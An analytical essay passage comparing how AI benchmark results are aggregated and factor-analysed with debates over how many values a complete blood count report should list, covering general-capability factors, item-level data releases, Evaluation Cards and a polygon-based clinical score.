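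The result also depends on the prediction method. The gain of 0.037 came from ridge regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and keeps the weights small. With tree-based methods, which repeatedly divide the models into groups, using three factors instead of the average increased the error by 0.23 for random forests and 0.18 for gradient boosting. Ridge regression is probably the better guide, because it predicted more accurately overall and trees often need more data than 96 models provide. However, Zhu's plan had not specified a method, which weakens the result.

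Zhu compared the three factors with the average score, so the result also doesn't establish that three factors are better than one. The first factor alone accounted for only 11% of the variation, much less than the average score did, probably because Zhu's way of calculating factor scores removes much of what the factors have in common.

The two results are compatible because parallel analysis detects a second factor only if it is large enough to stand out from chance among 96 models, but a weaker pattern can still improve predictions slightly. The pattern isn't specific to paid work, since the three factors improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks even more, by 0.048 on average. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three were still among the predictors, so the test can't show what a leaderboard would lose by dropping all four.

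### Newer models are better at almost everything

Benchmark scores can correlate strongly just because the models come from different years. Suppose one model from 2023 scores 20 on coding and 30 on writing, and another scores 30 on coding and 20 on writing. Of two models from 2026, one scores 80 on coding and 90 on writing, and the other scores 90 on coding and 80 on writing. Within each year, the model with the higher coding score has the lower writing score, yet the correlation across all four models is 0.95.

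A similar effect inflates real correlations. One benchmark in Epoch AI's comparison covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order.

In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the first factor. When Zhu removed the part of each score predicted by release date and repeated the analysis, the first factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 percentage points was just short of the 15-point threshold Zhu had set in advance, and Zhu reported it as a failure. The 95% interval ran from a rise of 5.3 points to a drop of 32.7, so the data are consistent with release date mattering a great deal or not at all. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the drop was larger, at 24.1 points.

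The adjustment also removes real progress, because newer models are usually more capable, so whether it is appropriate depends on the question. Someone studying a decade of AI development wants to include that progress, but a company choosing among models from the same few months needs to know how abilities correlate among those models.

There is little good evidence on whether AI abilities vary separately. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) divided models into periods and examined four benchmarks in each. One component, a weighted combination of the scores, accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% in the period starting September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering became common. The drop could mean that developers began to specialise, but the later period has just four models and the earlier one eight.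 Four models can produce at most three components, so even with random scores the largest would account for at least a third of the variation, and usually much more.

### Why studies find one, three, five or eight factors

Other studies report between one and eight factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one, which accounted for 75% of the total variation. Its data also came from Artificial Analysis, so it isn't fully independent of Zhu's result. Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023 and named them language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. Kearns kept five in a study of 19 puzzle-like tasks, and *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) kept eight.

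| Study | Models | Tests | Rule for keeping factors | Factors kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Parallel analysis | 3 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Eigenvalue above 1, and 85% of variance | 8 |

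The number of factors found depends heavily on the rule used to choose it. Maimon and colleagues used Kaiser's rule, which keeps any factor with an eigenvalue above 1, and also required the factors to account for 85% of the variance. Kaiser's rule tends to keep too many factors when there are many tests and few models. Random scores for 60 models on 44 tests would typically have a largest eigenvalue of about 3 and many others above 1. On Zhu's data, Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis both gave one factor, but the Bayesian information criterion gave four. That criterion favors adding a factor if it improves the fit enough to justify the added complexity, however little variation the factor accounts for.

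Maimon and colleagues repeatedly removed a random 30% of the models, and similar factors came back each time, which suggests the eight factors are not simply noise. With six or seven factors, some skills merged or vanished, and with nine or ten, the additional factors were redundant. Some of the eight still have weak support. For "social and ethical judgment", the strongest loading on any test was only 0.38. Maimon and colleagues don't claim that eight is the one correct number.

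Kearns and Zhu both used parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep, so the rule can't explain why Kearns found five and Zhu found one. Kearns had far more models, which lowers the threshold an eigenvalue must exceed, but Zhu's second eigenvalue of 0.91 would have fallen short even with thousands of models. The choice of tests probably matters more. Kearns's tasks included detecting sarcasm, following shuffled objects and working out who is lying, and correlations between tasks fell as low as 0.11.

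The scale of the scores also matters. Kearns's largest factor accounted for 72% of the common variance when the scores were plain percentages. Kearns then stretched the scale near its ends, so that a rise from 90 to 95% counted for more than one from 50 to 55%. This analysis produced two large factors instead of one, accounting for 41% and 37%. Adding model size hardly changed these shares, so the new scale seems to explain the shift. But when Zhu stretched the scale in a similar way, the first factor's share rose to 91.8%.

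A compromise is to keep a general factor and add a smaller one for each benchmark. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six structures using over 4,000 models' answers to individual questions from six benchmarks, and preferred this compromise. It fitted the correlations and predicted held-out answers well. A more flexible version fitted the correlations slightly better but predicted the held-out answers much worse.

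Even when a general factor dominates, a leaderboard's average can rank models differently from that factor. Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by the general factor, in an analysis that also allowed for model size, type of training and who had submitted each model. The new ranking correlated at 0.86 with the published one, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of the models in the top 1% kept its place in that group. An average may therefore be good enough to rule out weak models but still misidentify the best one.

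### What correlations cannot show

Three invented models take a coding test and a writing test.

| Model | Coding (%) | Writing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| F | 40 | 70 |
| G | 50 | 80 |
| H | 60 | 90 |

The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, so a factor analysis would find one factor that accounts for all of the variation. But every model scores 30 points lower on coding, and factor analysis removes this gap because it begins by subtracting each test's average. A buyer could learn from it that H is the best choice for both jobs, but not that H will fail 40% of the coding tasks. The gap between OpenAI's success rates for monitoring training runs and writing serving code could therefore matter a great deal even if the same agent were best at both.

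The 30-point gap doesn't prove that the models have less coding ability, since the coding questions may be harder. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the gap would count as a difference in benchmark difficulty. The failure rate still matters to someone who needs those coding tasks done, whatever the cause.

Correlations also can't explain why abilities rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. There may be one deep ability, and improving it makes a model better at everything. Or there may be many unrelated abilities, which developers train separately because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases. But if a developer stopped working on one ability, it would fall behind the rest only in the second case.

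The post found some evidence for the second possibility. After a large general component, a weaker one separated out models that were good at agentic tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Most of these models were versions of Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, had concentrated on coding agents. The weaker component was only borderline significant, so it isn't strong evidence.

A change in training that moves two abilities in opposite directions would be better evidence. Neusser's blisters gave this kind of evidence for blood cells. Hardy and colleagues found a possible case in AI models. After allowing for general ability, models that used a chat format, a common sign of training to follow instructions, did much better on IFEval, which tests instruction following. They did worse on MuSR, a test of less formal reasoning. But the study compared different models, not the same model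 before and after training, and the MuSR result varied a good deal with the choice of questions. Training copies of one model with and without the instruction data would be a more convincing test.

### Blood cells that rise together

Counts of different blood cell types sometimes rise together too, as they did in the 53-year-old man Doig and Thompson describe. Disease can also make them diverge, as pneumonia did in the hookworm patient and as untreated HIV does with CD4 and CD8 cells.

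These few cases show that cell types can vary separately in disease, but not that they usually do. Measuring how strongly the counts correlate across a population would require absolute counts from a large group of people. The result would depend on who was in the group, just as correlations between benchmarks depend on the models' release dates. For example, the correlation might be much lower among hospital patients with different infections than among healthy people.

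The percentages in a differential count would be misleading here. Because they add up to 100, each cell type's share tends to correlate negatively with the others, even if the actual numbers of cells are unrelated. Comparing these correlations with those between benchmarks would exaggerate how separately blood cell types vary.

The differential count could be useful even if the types of white blood cell usually rose and fell together. Doctors order it to find patients whose counts depart from the usual pattern, and the stronger the correlation, the more these exceptions stand out. The same applies to AI models. In Zhu's data, a version of Grok 4.3 that doesn't reason before answering scored 1.14 standard deviations higher on GDPval than its other results predicted. A company choosing a model for professional work by general capability alone could easily have passed it over.

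## How many numbers to report: shorter blood counts and fuller AI results

When two values nearly always rise and fall together, a reader learns little from seeing both. Haemoglobin is the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells, and haematocrit is the share of the blood's volume that red cells take up. A doctor can usually get the same information from either, but laboratories commonly print both. Some haematologists therefore want a much shorter blood count, while some AI researchers want evaluation papers to publish far more results.

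### Eight values to remove from the blood count

In *The evolution of the complete blood count*, Lichtman and Burack (2025) blame the length of modern reports largely on better machines. In the 1950s the engineer Wallace Coulter introduced an electronic counter that passes cells and an electric current through a small hole. Each cell disturbs the current in proportion to its volume, so the machine counts and measures cells at the same time. Later machines could produce about 30 values, and laboratories added many of them to their reports without much evidence that doctors needed them.

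*Variation in Complete Blood Count Reports Across US Hospitals* (Go, Go and colleagues, 2025) compared reports from 139 hospitals in 43 states. The reports listed 12 to 24 values, with a median of 21, and teaching hospitals differed little from community hospitals. The researchers saw the reports through a system for sharing medical records, so a hospital's own doctors may see a slightly different list.

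Lichtman and Burack consider eight of the usual values unnecessary. The red cell count and haematocrit add little to haemoglobin. The other six are the total white cell count and the percentages of the five white cell types, which can be calculated from the absolute counts. They propose three versions of the test, each for a different purpose.

| Values | Screening | Follow-up | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
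| Haemoglobin | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Platelet count | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total white cell count | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Absolute counts of the five white cell types | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Average size of red cells, and how much their size varies | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Absolute count of reticulocytes (young red cells) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All values | 3 | 7 | 10 |

The screening version is for check-ups of people who seem well, and the follow-up version is for patients with a known diagnosis. The diagnostic version is for patients with unexplained symptoms or findings, and it adds an examination of the blood film. Lichtman and Burack call the total white cell count obsolete when a report gives the absolute count of each type, but they keep it for screening, where it replaces the separate counts of the five types.

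The total is redundant only if every white cell belongs to one of the five types. In leukaemia many cells may be blasts or myelocytes, which are not among the five, so a total well above the sum of the five counts would be a warning. The diagnostic version includes a blood film, which makes up for leaving out the total. The follow-up version has no film, so a laboratory would have to report any blasts or myelocytes separately.

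The exact numbers are a matter of judgement. According to Go and colleagues, a 2023 version of the proposal had 5, 9 and 10 values.

### What doctors say they use

Lichtman and Burack support their proposal with surveys in which doctors relied on only a few values. One of these, *Trends of utilization of Complete Blood Count parameters for patient management* (Ahmed, Ghauri and colleagues, 2020), covered 217 doctors at four hospitals in Kashmir. About 80% or more rated haemoglobin, the total white cell count and the platelet count as frequently or always useful. Fewer gave that rating to any of the other eight values on the list.

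The survey is weak evidence for dropping the differential count from any version, because the doctors were not asked to rate the counts of separate white cell types. *How useful are complete blood count and reticulocyte reports to clinicians* (Birhaneselassie, Birhanu and colleagues, 2013) surveyed 408 clinicians in Addis Ababa. More than 85% often used four of 13 values, including the differential count.

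About four-fifths of the doctors in Kashmir said the amount of data was "just right", so most weren't asking for a shorter report either. Ahmed and colleagues recommended teaching doctors to use the neglected values. About half of the doctors preferred white cell percentages to absolute counts, although percentages can mislead. So a survey of preferences isn't enough to decide which numbers doctors should have, though it can show which ones they look at.

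### What a short screening test misses

Patient B, who had a severe shortage of neutrophils despite a normal total white cell count, would pass the three-value screening test if haemoglobin and platelets were also normal. The case for the short test therefore depends on how rare such patients are.

*The use of the white cell count and haemoglobin in combination* (Osei-Bimpong, McLean and colleagues, 2012) tested an even shorter screen, just the total white cell count and haemoglobin, on 2,191 patients at a London hospital. Both were normal in 939 patients. The rest of the blood count was also normal in 841 of these (89.6%), and the abnormalities in the other 98 were mild. Adding the platelet count, as Lichtman and Burack do, would have caught about 20 of the 98.

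The lowest neutrophil count among the 939 was 1,100 per microlitre, so none had a severe shortage like patient B's. The true rate of such shortages could still be as high as about 1 in 300. It is probably lower at routine check-ups, since doctors had requested the London patients' blood counts and a third of those patients were in hospital.

A short report also causes fewer false alarms. Cutting a report from 20 independent values to three lowers a healthy person's chance of at least one abnormal result from 64% to 14%. American patients can now see their results immediately, sometimes before their doctor does, so a trivial abnormality can lead to worried messages as well as further tests.

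Other haematologists worry more about what a short report leaves out. Takami (2026), in *How to Interpret the Complete Blood Count in Daily Practice*, warns that slight abnormalities in several kinds of blood cell at once can be an early sign of bone marrow failure or blood cancer. Pinto, Nogueira and Rios (2023), in *Hematological parameters*, studied 16 laboratories in a Brazilian city and complained that none reported every value its machine produced. Five machines counted red cells that still had a nucleus, for example, but no laboratory reported the count. The paper cites a study of 421 intensive-care patients in which 42% of those with such cells in their blood died in hospital.

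That is a good reason to report these cells in intensive care, but a much weaker one at routine check-ups, because healthy adults don't have them in their blood. The Brazilian and American complaints are therefore compatible if what the report includes depends on why the doctor ordered the test.

Changing what doctors order has worked on a large scale. Carpenter (2025) describes an alert at Massachusetts General Hospital that interrupted doctors as they ordered blood counts. The alert reduced blood counts with a differential by 32% and differentials done by hand by 22%. Changing the report itself may meet more resistance, judging by the title of a reply to the reformers, *Changing Complete Blood Count Would Be ‘Another Hassle’ for Medicine* (Sham, 2024).

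### The 2023 guidelines for AI results

AI papers, by contrast, tend to report too little detail. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, *Science*, 2023) cites an analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. It gives the example of BIG-bench, whose leaderboard combines results on more than 200 language tasks into one score. A task about understanding sports counts as much towards that score as one about cause and effect, though few people would call them equally important.

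Burnell and colleagues propose four guidelines.

1. Researchers should break results down by the features that affect performance, or that they expect to affect it. They should also explain how they calculated any aggregate score and describe the analyses they ran.
2. Benchmark designers should test specific abilities, vary the important features systematically and label each question with its features.
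3. Researchers should release every recorded result for every system on every question, including response times and partial answers where they have them.
4. Researchers should also release information about each question, including its labels.

The first guideline is to report more numbers in the paper itself, and the last two are to make the underlying data available. Burnell and colleagues want breakdowns "instead of, or alongside" aggregate scores, so a paper that follows the guidelines can still give an overall score.

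They also acknowledge that labelling every question takes work and that choosing useful features takes expertise. They advise researchers to use many varied questions, choose the features in advance where possible and correct for multiple comparisons, because small categories can produce patterns by chance. The right amount of detail depends on how serious a failure would be, and privacy may prevent researchers from releasing some results.

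Results for each question can show whether an AI system and a person make the same mistakes, which a table of categories cannot. Burnell and colleagues mention an AI system that was better overall than six radiologists at finding breast cancer in scans but missed several cancers that all six had found. Suppose an AI system and a radiologist each miss 10 of 100 cancers. If they miss the same 10, using both finds no more cancers than using one. If they have no misses in common, together they find all 100, although using both may also mean more false alarms. Their accuracies are the same either way, so a hospital needs a list of which cancers each one missed to decide whether to combine them.

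### OpenEval and Evaluation Cards

In 2026 two projects began to build what the guidelines had asked for. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenEval, an archive of 10 million responses to 155,000 benchmark questions. It stores each question, the models' responses and the scores for each response in a standard format so that researchers can combine results from different benchmarks.

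An earlier version of the paper, *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data* (February 2026), shows what item-level data can reveal about a test. BabiQA includes a set of questions meant to measure simple deduction. In a typical one, wolves are afraid of mice, Emily is a wolf, and the model must answer what Emily is afraid of. The researchers grouped about 1,000 of these questions by which models tended to get them right. Nearly all the questions with the answer "wolf" fell into one group and all those with the answer "sheep" into another, while those with the answers "mouse" and "cat" shared a third. Models that seemed to differ in deduction may therefore have differed partly in which animal they tended to name. A breakdown planned in advance would have missed this, because nobody would have thought to report accuracy by animal.

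The same paper uses the data to find faulty questions. For each question, it calculates the correlation between models' scores on that question and their scores on the rest of the test. The correlation should be positive, because stronger models should be more likely to get any given question right. On one of 567 questions from MMLU, the exam benchmark, it was −0.45, meaning that models with higher scores on the rest of the test tended to do worse on it. Such a question may be ambiguous or have a wrong official answer, and someone should check it before it counts toward any model's score.

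One objection is that published questions can end up in the training data of new models, which could then score well from memory. Jiang and colleagues reply that secrecy gives an advantage to whoever has access to the questions, and that open data help researchers detect the problem. Their reply is convincing for benchmarks already public, but less so for a new one. Its owners could publish each question's score and category while keeping the text secret. Readers could then recalculate category scores and error bars, though they could not find a pattern like the one in BabiQA without knowing the answers.

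The second project, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), traces published scores to their sources. It gives every score a path with five levels: a family of benchmarks, the collection that reported the score, the benchmark, the part of the benchmark and the scoring method. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scores 99.4% on "MATH" refers to accuracy on the advanced part of the MATH-500 benchmark, as reported by Artificial Analysis. Someone comparing it with another "MATH" score could see whether both came from the same test.

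Reuel and colleagues applied the system to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the published information lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of an answer. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had used the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. The 5% threshold doesn't account for chance, so some of these differences may mean little. But without the settings, a reader often can't tell whether a difference comes from chance or from how the organisations ran the test.

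### The area of a polygon

A single score can also be designed to penalise uneven performance. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) introduced one, PrIME-LLM, in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*. They tested 21 language models on 29 medical cases, three times each, and measured accuracy in five areas: differential diagnosis, choice of tests, final diagnosis, treatment and other questions. A differential diagnosis, which is unrelated to a differential blood count, is a list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms.

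To calculate the score, Rao and colleagues draw five axes from a central point, with equal angles between them, and mark the model's accuracy in one area on each axis. Joining the marks makes a pentagon. The score is its area divided by the area for a model with perfect accuracy. Two neighbouring accuracies a and b form a triangle with area ½ab × sin 72°. The constant cancels in the division, which leaves

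score = (ab + bc + cd + de + ea) / 5

This formula multiplies only neighbouring accuracies, so the score can depend on the order of the axes. The three invented models below all have an average accuracy of 0.7.

| Accuracies in order around the pentagon | Score |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 1, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.49 |

The first two models have the same five accuracies in a different order, but their scores differ by 0.05. The first scores higher than the perfectly even model, although the score is meant to penalize unevenness. Unevenness lowers a model's score less when its strong areas are next to each other, and can sometimes raise it.

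Rao and colleagues use the plain area, so their formula has this problem. Using the same order for every model makes the comparison consistent, but the order still affects the result. Averaging the score over all possible orders would solve the problem. This is the same as averaging the products of all ten pairs of accuracies, which gives 0.475 for both uneven models and 0.49 for the even one.

The order probably had little effect on the study's results, because real models are much less uneven than these examples. For accuracies of 0.75, 0.80, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.90, every order gives a score between 0.736 and 0.741, very close to the square of the average accuracy (0.86² ≈ 0.74).

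Rao and colleagues' main claim about the score was that accuracy had hidden important differences. Overall accuracy ranged only from 0.81 to 0.90, while PrIME-LLM scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.78. But squaring 0.81 and 0.90 gives 0.66 and 0.81, which widens the gap from 9 points to 15. Squaring also magnifies chance errors, so it doesn't make two models easier to tell apart. The rankings by accuracy and by PrIME-LLM were almost the same, with a Spearman correlation of 0.98, so the new score added little information about these models beyond their accuracy.

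Grok 4 had the highest PrIME-LLM score, though many differences among the leading models were not significant. Models built for reasoning averaged 0.76 and the others 0.67. The scores for separate areas were more informative. All the models did best on the final diagnosis and had trouble with differential diagnosis, where they often got more than 80% of the questions at least partly wrong. These were older models, and the study switched off optional reasoning settings and web search, so current systems may do better.

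The result for differential diagnosis also depends heavily on how much credit a partly correct answer gets. According to Peter Attia MD, a health website, accuracy was about 75% when partly correct answers counted. The questions asked the model to select every correct option. If a question has six options and a model judges each one correctly 75% of the time, independently, it gets all six right only 18% of the time. The 75% might matter to a doctor who wants a few ideas to consider, but the 18% should matter to one who relies on the model for a complete list. The PrIME-LLM score can't show the difference between partly and fully correct answers.

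If a report has room for only two numbers, the average and the lowest of the five accuracies would be a better choice than a polygon. Neither depends on the order of the axes, and the lowest accuracy shows how severe the worst weakness is.

### Showing less and keeping more

The two reforms conflict less than they seem to. Lichtman and Burack are mainly concerned with what doctors see, while much of what Burnell and colleagues want is data for other researchers to analyse. A laboratory could store all 30 values and show doctors only three, and an AI company could publish a short summary and separately release the result for every question.

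Evaluation Cards already work in a similar way. They use the same records to produce a summary view for readers such as policymakers and a research view for specialists. If two tests of a model used different settings, the research view lists the settings and the summary view shows a plain-language warning. Interviewees liked the system, but Reuel and colleagues have not yet tested whether it leads to better decisions.

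The case for keeping detailed data is stronger in AI than in routine blood testing. A doctor usually knows why a patient needs a blood count and can order a longer one if the short one isn't enough. An AI developer publishes results once for many readers, whose purposes it can't predict. Repeating the test can be expensive, and it's impossible once the model is no longer available. Detailed results also let researchers regroup the questions later, as separate counts let doctors regroup transitional cells.

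Fitting a report to its purpose makes sense in AI too. A company choosing which of 50 models to try could begin with an overall score, which is usually enough to rule out the weak ones. After choosing one, it needs to check each new version on the kinds of work it relies on, much as a doctor follows a patient with a known diagnosis. If complaints increase, its engineers need the individual answers to find out why. A leaderboard that lets users choose their own topics and weights can serve some of these purposes but can't replace the individual answers.

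The proposals do conflict over what readers see first. Burnell and colleagues want breakdowns in the published paper, and stored data are a poor substitute if nobody looks at them. Patient B's neutrophil count could be in the laboratory's computer while the doctor saw only three normal values. A laboratory could prevent this by adding any stored value to the short report when it crosses a strict danger limit, such as a neutrophil count below 500. A strict limit would cause few false alarms, and most patients would still get three numbers. An AI summary could similarly show any category whose accuracy falls below a preset limit, as long as the category has enough questions to measure it.
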